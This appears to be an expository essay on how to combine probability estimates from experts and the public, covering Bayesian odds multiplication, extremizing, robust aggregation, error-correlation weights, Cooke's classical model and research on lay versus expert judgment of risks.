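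In *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues argue that a good rule for learning from other people's opinions must allow for this kind of synergy. In one of their examples, you and a friend watch a horse race and are each 80% confident that Horse A won. If your friend is more likely to say 80% when A has won than when it has lost, hearing this should make you more than 80% confident. The paper's rule multiplies your odds of 4 to 1 by your friend's, which gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. Averaging would leave you at 80%. Franz Dietrich showed in 2010 that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) gives a simple way to see this, and shows that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts.

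The horse race has no obvious favourite, so the simple version of the rule assumes a prior of 50%. Easwaran and colleagues modify it for people who share background knowledge. About 80% of days in Southern California are sunny, so friends there who put the chance of a sunny Saturday at 80% tell you nothing new. If everyone starts at 70% and two people then gather separate evidence and report 80%, the right answer is 87%. The simple version, which ignores the shared starting point, would give 94%.

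This makes the answer depend heavily on the prior, in a direction that may seem backwards. For any two fixed opinions, a lower prior gives a higher answer, because the groups must have had stronger evidence to move from the prior to their opinions. If the toxicologists say 2.2% and the neighbours say 25%, but only one solvent in a hundred is harmful, independent evidence gives 42% instead of 6.25%. The nuclear experts' 0.12% and the graduates' 1% would combine to 0.24% with a prior of 0.5%, and to 2.4% with a prior of 0.05%. There is no agreed prior for human extinction by nuclear weapons, so even an outsider who was sure that the evidence was independent could not say whether the answer falls between the two estimates.

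Forecasters use a practical version of synergy called extremizing. They average several people's log odds and then multiply the result by a number greater than 1, which pushes the pooled forecast further from 50%. They reason that each forecaster has some evidence the others lack, so the group knows more than its average member. Tammet and colleagues cite studies of forecasting tournaments in which extremizing improved scores. With two forecasters, multiplying the average by 2 is the same as multiplying their odds together.

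For rare risks, however, extremizing can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Its neutral point is 50%, so any two figures below 50% count as evidence against the event. If the experts say 5% and the public says 10%, extremizing by a factor of 2 gives 0.6%. But if the prior is 1% and the two groups have independent evidence, the right answer is 37%. Forecasters who want to extremize estimates of a rare risk should move them away from the base rate, which is how often such events occur in comparable cases, rather than away from 50%.

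### Is the public's figure evidence at all?

So far the outsider has assumed that each group's figure is what a sensible person would believe on that group's evidence. This may not be true of the public's figure. Easwaran and colleagues discuss a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about the Los Angeles Clippers. If you think this fan typically says 60% when there is no special reason to expect a win, hearing 60% should leave your confidence unchanged, and only a higher figure should raise it.

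The same correction can change the answer in the solvent case. If people who live near solvent factories say 25% on average whether or not the solvent is harmful, these neighbours' 25% has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the outsider should stay with the toxicologists at 2.2%. If people near such factories normally say 40%, these neighbours are less worried than usual. Their 25% then has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and the outsider should go down to 1.1%, below both groups.

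Someone who treats the public's 25% as a reason for alarm therefore needs some idea of what the public would have said about a safe solvent. Likewise, if an industry's toxicologists say 2.2% about nearly every solvent they examine, their figure is weak evidence about this one.

### Can an average ever be the Bayesian answer?

The philosopher Richard Bradley argued that averaging with fixed weights agrees with Bayes' theorem only in the trivial case where the experts always report the same figure, which counts against using it as a shortcut. He considered an outsider who shares a prior with two experts, each of whom has since learned more. If the outsider hears from just one of them, they should adopt that expert's credence in full. If one expert has learned that the claim is false and reports 0%, the outsider should go to 0% whatever the other expert says. But an average that gives fixed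 positive weight to both will stay above 0% if the other expert's figure is above 0%. To match Bayes' theorem, the weights would have to depend on what the experts report.

Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, identified a mathematical error in Bradley's paper that invalidates its main result, so his general conclusion about weights is not a safe reason to reject averages. But a short argument shows that the plain average of two experts' opinions, which gives no weight to the outsider's own prior, still has a serious problem.

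Suppose you would adopt either expert's figure if you heard it alone, and should always take the midpoint after hearing both. Say your prior is 10% and the first expert reports 25%. You now believe 25%, and a Bayesian can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. So you must expect the second expert to report 25% on average, or you would expect the midpoint to move you away from 25%. By the same reasoning, whenever the second expert reports a figure, you must expect the first to report that same figure on average. But when two people have different evidence, an unusually high report from one normally goes with a less extreme report from the other. Both expectations can hold only if the experts always agree.

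Steele (2012), in *Testimony as Evidence*, partly defends averaging. She addresses an earlier objection by Bradley and problems that arise when someone updates on several people's opinions. In Easwaran and colleagues' version of one such problem, the result depends on the order in which the person meets the others. A person at 30% who averages first with someone at 50% and then with someone at 80% ends up at 60%, but the opposite order gives 52.5%. Steele finds that averaging can survive these objections only if one interprets its weights in an extremely nuanced way. She then proposes a role that the weights in any shortcut like averaging should play, and standard averaging does not fit it.

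The weights are hard to interpret, as the solvent example shows. To get 6.25% by averaging 2.2% and 25%, the toxicologists need 82% of the weight. If their test had been less reassuring and they had said 5%, combining the two estimates as independent evidence would give 13.6%, and their weight would have to fall to 57%. Their training would be the same, so the weight can't simply measure how much respect they deserve. An average can reproduce any answer inside the range if you choose the weights afterwards, but then the answer comes from the Bayesian calculation.

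### How much do the two groups share?

Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, argues that you can't combine two experts' opinions properly without knowing how their evidence is related. He credits J. Dmitri Gallow, as well as Bradley, with a proof that taking the arithmetic mean of experts' opinions is incompatible with Bayesian updating on what they say. His own argument uses an urn of 50 marbles, half of them white. Someone secretly marks one marble, and the question is whether it is white. One expert, Ivy, sees a jar containing the marked marble and nine others, without knowing which is marked. If seven of the ten are white, she says 70%. Another expert, Zack, then examines a jar containing the marked marble and others, some or all of which weren't in Ivy's jar.

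If all nine companions are new, the experts' evidence is independent given the truth, and when both say 70%, the right answer is 84%. If none is new, Zack has seen the same jar and his 70% adds nothing to Ivy's. Weatherson calculated the exact answers for the cases in between by computer and found that they move away from 50% in nearly equal steps as the number of new marbles grows. In his model, it works well to mix the average of the log odds with the result of multiplying the odds, in proportion to how much of the evidence you think is independent.

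Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that share one observation, which is 80% accurate, and each have one of their own, which is 75% accurate. They multiplied both sources' log odds by the same number and added the results, trying every multiplier in a wide range. The best multiplier was 0.6, which gives a slightly more extreme answer than averaging (a multiplier of 0.5), but it still left a substantial error.

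One example shows why no multiplier can work. Suppose the prior is 50%, the shared observation is 80% accurate and points to danger, and each private observation is 75% accurate and points to safety. Each source then puts the odds of danger at 4 to 3, or 57%. Someone with all three observations would count the shared one once, along with both private ones, and put the odds at 4 to 9, or 31%. The combined answer should lean towards safety even though each source leans towards danger. Something like this could happen if everyone has read the same frightening report about the solvent, while the toxicologists and the neighbours each have their own reasons to think it is safe.

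The two results probably differ because Weatherson's experts have many small pieces of evidence, so the marbles they share tend to resemble the ones they don't. A few strong pieces of evidence can easily support different conclusions. An outsider then needs to know which evidence the groups share and what it shows, not just roughly how much they share.

Weatherson's last example is closer to the usual relation between experts and the public, because one person has more evidence than the other. A coin toss decides which expert sees a jar of 20 marbles. The other sees only ten of those 20, and the outsider doesn't know who saw which. The outsider should usually side with the expert whose view is further from the prior, because a strong view is a sign of strong evidence and that expert has probably seen all 20 marbles. If one expert says 60% and the other says 90%, the outsider should say 90%.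 If they say 30% and 60%, the outsider should say about 35%.

That inference depends on both people being rational. A frightened neighbour's estimate may be far from the prior for reasons unrelated to evidence, and so may that of a toxicologist whose employer makes the solvent. If the outsider already knows that the toxicologists have all the public's evidence and more, the strength of the public's view is irrelevant and the outsider should adopt the toxicologists' figure.

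Weatherson leaves a large problem open. In all his examples, each expert reports before hearing what the other thinks. In models of this kind, rational experts who know each other's credences must end up agreeing. Real experts often still disagree after learning each other's views, as do experts and the public. A toxicologist who knows that the neighbours are worried and still says 2.2% may have considered why they are worried and already updated on it, in which case the outsider should not do so again. Or the toxicologist may have dismissed the worry without thought. The figure is the same in both cases, so the outsider has to find out whether the toxicologist took the worry into account.

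### What if nobody knows how the evidence is related?

An outsider who can't find out how the evidence is arranged might look for a rule that does tolerably well under any arrangement, which is the aim of robust aggregation. Researchers compare each rule with an ideal observer who knows the prior, sees all the evidence and applies Bayes' theorem. A rule's regret is the average squared gap between its answer and the observer's. The researchers look for the arrangement of evidence that makes this regret as large as possible, and prefer the rule whose largest regret is smallest. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) made this search practical for the arithmetic mean. It showed that the worst case can be found among arrangements that allow each forecaster only two possible reports, which leaves just five unknown numbers to try.

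Even when the evidence is independent given the truth, the mean has a worst-case regret of 0.0625. It reaches this figure when one forecaster knows the answer and says 0% or 100%, while the other knows nothing and says 50%. The mean is then 25% or 75%, which is 25 percentage points from the truth, and 0.25 squared is 0.0625. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) describes a computer-designed rule with a worst-case regret of 0.0226. One reason the mean does worse is that it doesn't follow a forecaster who is almost certain when the other is unsure.

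These figures assume that the underlying state of the world settles whether the event happens. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) drop that assumption in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*. In their model the world is in one of two states, each of which gives the event a certain chance, such as 21%, and the outsider doesn't know those chances. The mean's worst-case regret is still 0.0625. They find a simple rule that reduces it to 0.0255, and prove that no rule can get below 0.0234. Their rule multiplies each forecaster's log odds by 0.585 and adds the results. A multiplier of 0.5 would average the log odds, and 1 would multiply the odds in full. So when the evidence is independent but the prior is unknown, the rule with the best guarantee in their comparison is slightly more extreme than averaging log odds.

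For the solvent, where the experts say 2.2% and the public says 25%, this rule gives 5.4%, not far from the 6.25% that someone who knew the prior would calculate. If the experts say 5% and the public says 10%, it gives 4.7%, just below both estimates, but the right answer with a prior of 1% is 37%. The rule doesn't use the prior and, like extremizing, treats 50% as neutral.

Chen and colleagues also consider the case where one forecaster has all the other's evidence but the outsider doesn't know which one. The best possible guarantee is then 0.0225. Weighting each forecast by its precision achieves it, so a figure near 0% or 100% counts for more than one near 50%. This resembles Weatherson's advice to follow the stronger view.

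If the outsider knows nothing about how the two forecasters' evidence is related, no rule can guarantee a worst-case regret below 0.25, which is what the outsider gets by ignoring both forecasters and always saying 50%. Suppose two people each see a different coin toss, and the claim is that the two coins match. Each person says 50%, although together they would know the answer. The outsider hears the same two reports whether the claim is true or false, and so can do no better than 50%.

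When you don't know how the evidence is related, these results don't support taking the arithmetic mean, because its guarantee is more than twice as bad as that of the best rules. They give some support to a formula close to the average of the log odds, but only for two forecasters who reason correctly from independent evidence, and the public may not meet those conditions. The results are also little help with rare disasters, because differences between small probabilities barely affect squared error. Saying 1% when the ideal observer would say 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to the regret. The result for complete ignorance can't be sensible advice about nuclear extinction, for which 50% would be an absurd estimate. People who disagree about such a risk usually know something about base rates and where each group gets its information, and they should use it.

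Simulations by Tammet and colleagues show roughly how much a repeat bettor loses by combining probabilities the wrong way. If the evidence is independent and the bettor uses the arithmetic mean, after 100 bets they have about 1/478 of what an ideal bettor would have. Multiplying the odds when the reports describe alternative cases loses nearly as much. Averaging the log odds loses almost nothing with alternative cases, and with independent evidence it does better than the arithmetic mean, though still much worse than multiplying the odds. It is therefore a reasonable fallback, at least for the moderate probabilities in these simulations.

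Using records of past forecasts can work much better than any fallback. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, study how to combine experts' forecasts when someone, such as a hospital, has these records. In one of their examples, there are three equally common types of case. One expert can't tell the first two types apart and says 30% for both, but says 70% for the third. Another says 10% for the first type but can't tell the other two apart and says 60% for both. If each forecast is right on average for the cases it covers, simple arithmetic gives the true risks as 10%, 50% and 70%. For the second type, the true risk lies between the experts' forecasts of 30% and 60%. For the first and third types, one expert is exactly right, so any compromise would be less accurate.

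## How much weight do accuracy and shared error earn?

An outsider with records of past estimates can compare experts and the public as if they were two thermometers giving different readings. The one that has usually been closer to the truth should get more weight, but the other may still be useful if it is wrong on different occasions. The public's weight should therefore depend on how large its errors are and how much the experts share them.

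Both groups' errors have to be measured on the same scale, and log odds again suit small risks. The true value has to be a frequency, such as how often comparable solvents turn out to be harmful, because a single event either happens or doesn't. The starting assumption is that neither group is too high or too low on average. The experts' typical error, *s*, is the square root of their average squared error. The public's typical error is *r* times *s*, so if *r* is 2, the public is typically twice as far off. The correlation between the two groups' errors, *c*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the groups always go wrong in the same direction and in the same proportion.

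### The best weight on the public

Give the public a weight of *v* and the experts the remaining 1 − *v*. The error of the combined estimate is the same weighted average of the two groups' errors, so its average squared error is:

s² × [(1 − v)² + v²r² + 2v(1 − v)cr]

The first term in the brackets comes from the experts' errors, the second from the public's, and the third from the overlap between them. As *v* rises, the total traces a U-shaped curve. Setting the slope to zero gives the lowest point:

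v = (1 − cr)/(1 + r² − 2cr)

If the errors are uncorrelated, the public's weight simplifies to 1/(1 + r²). A public that is typically twice as far off as the experts should then get 20% of the weight, and one that is three times as far off, 10%. For groups of any size with uncorrelated errors, Martini and Sprenger make each person's weight proportional to 1 divided by that person's average squared error. They trace this line of work to Bates and Granger in 1969.

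The best weight for the public's figure is positive only if *c* is below 1/*r*. A public that is twice as far off as the experts deserves some weight if the correlation is below 0.5, and none if it is exactly 0.5. Above 0.5 the formula gives a negative weight, which means moving away from the public's figure. This can make sense in principle if the public exaggerates the experts' mistakes, because its figure then shows which way the experts have probably gone wrong. But a small misjudgment of *c* can change the sign of the weight, so using a negative weight requires very good records.

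The table shows the typical error of the combined estimate as a percentage of the experts' own.

| Public's error relative to experts' (r) | Correlation (c) | Best weight on the public | Error with the best weight | Error with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 87% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 31% | 83% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 14% | 98% | 109% |
| 2 | 0 | 20% | 89% | 112% |
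| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 132% |
| 3 | 0 | 10% | 95% | 158% |
| 3 | 0.5 | −7% | 98% | 180% |

If the public is three times as far off as the experts and their errors are unrelated, giving the public's judgment the best possible weight would reduce the error by only 5% compared with using the experts' judgment alone. Splitting the difference would increase it by 58%.

The U-shaped curve is symmetrical, so any weight between zero and twice the best weight does better than the experts alone. An equal split therefore helps only if the best weight on the public is more than 25%, which is true when:

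r² + 2cr < 3

If expert and public errors are uncorrelated, the public can be up to 1.73 times as far off as the experts before an equal split becomes less accurate than the experts' judgment alone. The limit falls to 1.30 if the correlation is 0.5 and to 1.11 if it is 0.8. These limits are strict, but studies of accuracy have to establish how large the correlation is for risks.

In the solvent example, the toxicologists said 2.2% and the neighbours said 25%. If the neighbours are typically twice as far off and the errors are unrelated, a 20% weight on their log odds gives 3.7%, compared with 7.9% for an equal split. (As before, this assumes that both groups are reading the same evidence.)

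### Errors on opposite sides of the truth

Suppose a chemical causes 100 illnesses a year. If the experts say 80 and the public says 140, the average is 110, which is closer to the truth than either estimate. If the experts instead say 120 and the public says 180, the average is 150, which is much further off than the experts' estimate. The first two estimates fall on either side of the truth, so their errors partly cancel when averaged. When both estimates are too high, the error of the average is halfway between their errors.

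When both estimates are on the same side of the truth, an equal split beats the experts' estimate only if the public's estimate is closer to the truth. When the truth lies between the two estimates, an equal split beats the experts' estimate as long as the public's error is less than three times theirs. This second case becomes rarer as the two groups' errors become more correlated. If the errors follow a bell curve, the truth lies between the estimates half the time when the errors are uncorrelated, a third of the time when the correlation is 0.5, and about a fifth of the time when it is 0.8.

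Many people overlook how errors in opposite directions cancel when forecasts are averaged. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early draft of a paper published in 2014, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) described five members of a film committee whose attendance forecasts were off by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. They asked 96 adults how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, and 67 answered 30. That would be right only if all five always missed in the same direction. If the forecasts ever bracketed the actual attendance, with some too high and others too low, the average would typically be off by less than 30.

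A bias common to a whole group is a different problem. If people who live near factories always put the odds of harm four times too high, asking more of them won't help, but dividing their odds by four will. If nobody knows the size of the bias, it counts as part of the group's typical error. Both formulas above still hold, provided that *r* and *c* describe the groups' total errors, biases included. (The correlation is then the average product of the two groups' errors, divided by the product of their typical errors.)

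The direction of the biases can matter as much as their size. Suppose each group has random errors with a typical size of 1, unrelated to the other group's. If both groups are also 1 unit too high on average, each has a typical error of 1.41 and *c* is 0.5. Averaging them reduces the error only to 1.22, and adding more groups with the same bias could never bring it below 1. If one group is 1 unit too high and the other 1 unit too low, *c* is −0.5 and averaging reduces the error to 0.71. Martini and Sprenger imagine an environmentalist and an employee of a developer assessing the likely damage to a habitat. Even if both are honest and share the same information, they will usually give quite different answers. If two such people err in opposite directions, averaging their answers reduces the error a lot. But a gap between their answers doesn't show that they err in opposite directions, because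 one of them may be right.

### A large public is not a large sample

A survey of 1,000 people might seem to make up in numbers for what each person lacks in accuracy. It does so only for errors that people make separately. Suppose all 1,000 are about equally accurate, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then 30% of each person's average squared error comes from a part that everyone shares, and 70% from a part that is their own. Averaging divides the second part by 1,000 and leaves the first alone, so the group's average squared error is 0.3 + 0.7/1,000, or 0.3007 times one person's. With fully independent errors, an average of 3.3 people would do as well. In general, if the correlation between members is *k*, then *n* people are worth this many independent judges:

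n/[1 + (n − 1)k]

When people's judgments have a correlation of 0.3, ten people are worth 2.7 independent judges, and a million are worth no more than 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that, in general, dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and found that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". The practical question is the title of a later note, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991).

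The correlation of errors within each group can greatly change the weight a poll should get. Suppose a typical layperson is four times as far off as a typical expert, and a poll of 1,000 laypeople disagrees with a panel of ten experts. If everyone's errors were independent, the poll's average would be more accurate than the panel's (*r* = 0.4) and should get 86% of the weight. If errors within each group correlate at 0.3 but the two groups' errors are unrelated, *r* is 3.6 and the poll should get 7%.

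Even a 7% weight for the public may be too much. Averaging removes people's separate errors and leaves the shared ones, so the errors of two groups' averages are more strongly correlated than the errors of two individuals. If one layperson's error and one expert's error have a correlation of only 0.1, the correlation between the errors of the poll's average and the panel's average is 0.30. The poll's average is 3.6 times as far off as the panel's, so it should get positive weight only if that correlation is below 0.28. In this example, a slight tendency for laypeople and experts to make the same mistakes is enough to make the poll useless for correcting the panel's estimate.

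Averaging can still be a good idea among people of similar ability. In the football contest that Reeves and Pennock analysed, only 5% of players scored better than the average randomly chosen group of ten, and only 6 of the 2,231 players beat the average of the whole crowd. Most of the improvement came from the first few extra forecasts, as the formula would suggest. But the players were fans who had chosen to enter and were all forecasting the same games, so the results don't show that a toxicologist should defer to a crowd.

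### When to average and when to choose

In 2009, the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick compared two ways to use another person's estimate: averaging it with your own, or choosing whichever seems better. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) summarise their model in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. The best strategy depends on how much the two people differ in accuracy, how likely you are to spot the better one, and how far their information overlaps. Averaging is better in most situations, but choosing is better if one person is clearly much more able. Mannes and colleagues give the example of a cardiac arrest in a restaurant, where the other diners should look for a doctor rather than poll one another. The advantage of choosing grows if the two people share a bias.

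Soll and Larrick also ran four experiments, in which participants chose one of two estimates in close to half of cases and averaged them in only about a fifth. Mannes and colleagues give figures for one representative study, in which people kept their own estimate 36% of the time, adopted the adviser's 10% of the time, and ended up near the midpoint 17.5% of the time. Most people seem to choose one estimate too often, and to favour their own too often when they do.

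Bednarik and Schultze add unequal weighting as a third strategy and ask what happens when people misjudge their relative ability. Suppose two people are equally accurate, but one thinks their own average squared error is a third of the other's. That person will give their own estimate 75% of the weight. This reduces their squared error by 37.5%, compared with 50% for a plain average and no reduction for keeping their own estimate. So rough weights can still capture most of the benefit. Martini and Sprenger report a related result, which Sprenger proved with Dominik Klein. If people's errors are independent and unbiased, any set of weights between equal weights and the best ones is more accurate than equal weights. An outsider who knows that experts are better, but not by how much, can therefore safely move some way from an equal split towards the experts.

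### Small crowds and useful outsiders

Picking the single best expert is hard. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 forecasters surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* for the second half of 2005, but Sohn's forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Mannes and colleagues tested an intermediate strategy of ranking people by past accuracy and averaging the judgments of the top few.

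One study used 40 sets of experimental data, with about 31,700 estimates of things like distances and prices by nearly 1,400 people, and about 28,000 professional forecasts of six American economic indicators from 1969 to 2009. In the experiments, the average of everyone's estimates had an error 37% smaller than the average person's. Following the person with the best record so far reduced the error by only 25%, while small crowds of two to ten people reduced it by 42% on average. For the economists, averaging everyone's forecasts reduced the error by 21%, following the one with the best record reduced it by 10%, and averaging the three who had done best in the previous period reduced it by 25%.

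The researchers then had 80 students bet on the forecasts of 11 economists over 24 periods. Students who could pick either one economist or the average of all 11 picked a single economist 80% of the time. When they could also pick a subset, they picked one 59% of the time, usually with only two economists in it. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always picking the average of all 11.

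These studies support averaging several good judges, but they don't support including everybody. They also provide little evidence about how to combine groups with very different levels of knowledge, because the economists in each panel were all professionals and the experimental participants were all answering everyday questions.

Past accuracy may not be the best guide to who belongs in the crowd, either. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measured each forecaster's contribution by removing that person and checking whether the crowd's average score got worse. They then averaged the forecasts of only those with positive contributions, giving more weight to people who contributed more. Their first data came from a website where 1,233 volunteers gave probabilities for 104 events in politics, business and other fields. Of the 420 volunteers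 who had forecast at least ten events, about 220 had made a positive contribution.

On a scale where 100 is perfect and saying 50% every time earns 75, a plain average of the 420 people's forecasts scored 83.7. The contribution weights raised this to 88.3, while weights based on each person's own past scores lowered it to 77.4. Budescu and Chen tested each set of weights on events not used to set them. The contribution weights beat the plain average on 71 of 90 later events, though they did worse on questions about the economy.

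They explain the difference by correlation. When nearly everyone gets an event right, a good score is weak evidence of who knows more. Someone who is right when most of the crowd is wrong has a high contribution, even with an ordinary record overall. The formula for two groups shows the same effect. In the table above, a public that is twice as far off as the experts but has unrelated errors can reduce the combined error by 11%. One that is only 1.5 times as far off, but whose errors correlate with the experts' at 0.5, can reduce it by just 2%. So the value of the public's judgment depends both on how accurate it is compared with the experts' and on whether the public tends to be right when the experts are wrong.

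In a second study, Budescu and Chen applied the method to professional forecasts made for the European Central Bank from 1999 to 2011. For inflation, the plain average scored 57.9, barely above the 57.2 for spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes. The contribution weights scored 61.0, and a plain average of the top six contributors scored 62.6. That last figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose six after trying every group size. Better weights can't help much when nobody in the group forecasts well. For economic growth, the plain average scored 53.4 and the weighted one 54.5, both worse than an even spread.

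### Weighting by test questions

Many serious risks have no record of past forecasts. Roger Cooke's classical model creates one by testing the experts. They answer the questions that matter along with others from their own field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. In one study, 48 experts on food-borne disease had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the correct number was 200.

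Experts give a middle estimate and a range that they think is 90% likely to contain the truth. The analyst then gives each expert two scores based on their answers to the test questions. Statistical accuracy is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as bad as the expert's if their stated probabilities were right. For example, if 7 of 10 true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, the chance of at least that many misses by bad luck alone is about 1 in 110,000, so the expert scores very low. The other score, information, is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a threshold get no weight. The analyst uses these weights to take an arithmetic average of the experts' probability distributions.

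Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared these weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Cooke's weights did better in 32, but this test used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them. The statistician Robert Clemen had pointed out that a fair test needs separate questions. When he tried this on 14 older studies, Cooke's weights did better in 9, which could easily be chance. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to judge them, Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies.

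With more data, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found that performance-based weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. The advantage came from their narrower ranges. On statistical accuracy alone, equal weights scored slightly better, 0.54 against 0.43.

In the same paper, averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from Cooke's method. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights gave errors only about 13% larger than Cooke's. For a best estimate, then, getting experts to state their uncertainty seems to matter more than working out who deserves the most weight.

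Experts' accuracy differs by more than luck on a short test would explain. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would produce only two or three such cases. The weights given to individual experts can still be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which 13 questions set the weights.

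In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) describe a deeper objection from Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who argue that the test mainly measures skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little but states suitably wide ranges might outrank a real expert who is overconfident. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward good calibration, and that there is no reason to doubt that it carries over from the test to the real questions. Rae and Alexander think that combining several experts' judgments helps, but they see no evidence that complicated processing beats simple combination.

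The later results suggest that Cooke's weights perform modestly better than equal weights, at least on questions like those in the test, though Cooke co-wrote both papers that report this. The case for his weights is weaker for an unprecedented disaster, because it is hard to write test questions that resemble the real ones. Equal weights among qualified experts are a reasonable choice in that case.

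That doesn't extend to equal weights between experts and the public. About three quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data had statistical accuracy so poor that a standard test would reject their stated probabilities, even though the questions were about their own field. This is a reason to doubt narrow expert ranges, but it isn't evidence that laypeople would do better. To find out, analysts could give the public the same test and check whether the public's errors tend to fall on the same side as the experts'.

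## Are experts more accurate than laypeople about risk?

How much weight lay judgments deserve depends on how accurate each group usually is. To measure that, researchers have to ask both groups the same question, but in the best-known comparison, experts and laypeople may have answered different ones.

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from spray cans to nuclear power. According to *Rating the Risks*, each person ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. The laypeople were university students and members of the League of Women Voters and the Active Club, a community service organisation for business and professional people. The researchers also recruited 15 professionals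 as experts.

They then compared the ratings with the best estimates of yearly deaths, which they could find for 25 of the items. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) report in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that the experts' ratings correlated with deaths at 0.92, the League members' at 0.62, the Active Club's at 0.56 and the students' at 0.50.

This result shows greater accuracy among the experts only if the laypeople were also trying to rate the items by deaths. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that the experts used "risk" to mean yearly fatalities and that the laypeople did not. But the instructions asked about the risk of dying across American society, so some of the gap may be error by the laypeople.

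### What goes into a lay rating

All four groups also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as how familiar the risk is, whether people take it voluntarily, and how much they dread it. The experts' answers were similar to everyone else's. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people saw them as more familiar, more voluntary, less dreaded and less risky.

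The researchers could predict the students' and League members' ratings of risk almost perfectly from how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The experts' ratings, however, were not related to any of the nine characteristics.

The possibility of a disaster seemed to explain much or all of the public's high rating for nuclear power, though it mattered little for most of the other items. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year turned out to be a disastrous one for nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected 100,000. The government's Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. This part of the dispute is about a matter of fact, so it makes sense to ask whose figure is better. (Some respondents may have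 included later cancers, which a count of prompt deaths leaves out.)

Averaging experts' and laypeople's overall risk ratings can produce a meaningless number. Suppose an expert gives nuclear power a 10 because it kills very few people in a normal year, and a layperson gives it 200. The geometric mean is 45. This is not a sensible estimate of yearly deaths, because the layperson may agree with the expert about those and have chosen 200 for other reasons. It also doesn't measure dread or the potential for disaster, because the expert considered neither. An outsider would learn more by asking both people how many deaths they expect in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

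Experts can cause similar confusion themselves. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a Group 1 carcinogen. The label means that processed meat can cause cancer, but does not indicate how much it raises the risk. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), the announcement caused widespread alarm largely because it didn't make this distinction clear. An outsider who averaged the public's estimate of the risk with an epidemiologist's would have included this misunderstanding in the result.

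In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, Margolis (1997) doubts that qualities like dread and unfamiliarity cause the public's fears. Expected harm isn't on the list of 19 characteristics he examines that go with greater public concern, yet people asked why they worry about something nearly always start by saying that it is dangerous. He suspects that many of the listed characteristics are effects of fear, or reasons people give for it afterwards. For instance, people call driving a voluntary risk, though most of them have to travel by car and none of them choose to encounter drunk drivers. When a truck carrying low-level nuclear waste got stuck under an overpass in New York in 1986, nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, but the local news covered it intensely because people already thought of nuclear waste as dangerous.

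If Margolis is right, a high lay rating often reflects a mistaken belief about harm, and experts and the public are disagreeing about the same thing. The near-perfect prediction of lay ratings doesn't show whether he is right, because the same people rated both dread and risk, and either rating could have influenced the other. Neither account supports averaging expert and lay ratings, since they measure different things if Slovic is right, and the public's rating is usually just less accurate if Margolis is.

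### How well do people judge causes of death?

Asking people directly how often things kill avoids most of this ambiguity. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) used 41 causes of death with known US rates. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 League members judged which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more people, and how many times more. The students picked the right cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups were generally right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other.

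Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students knew that strokes killed more. Their average answer was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but the students thought tornadoes killed more. The median student's ratios were typically wrong by a factor of 22.5, and the median League member's by a factor of 17.6.

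In another experiment, students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. They tended to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Their estimates still rose with the true figures, with a correlation of about 0.9 in logarithms, but the true figures covered such a wide range that the estimates could still be far off. The estimates also depended on how the question was asked. Students who were first told that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year gave higher average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than students who were first told that electrocution killed 1,000. Changing the format had a much bigger effect on the graduates who estimated the risk of human extinction.

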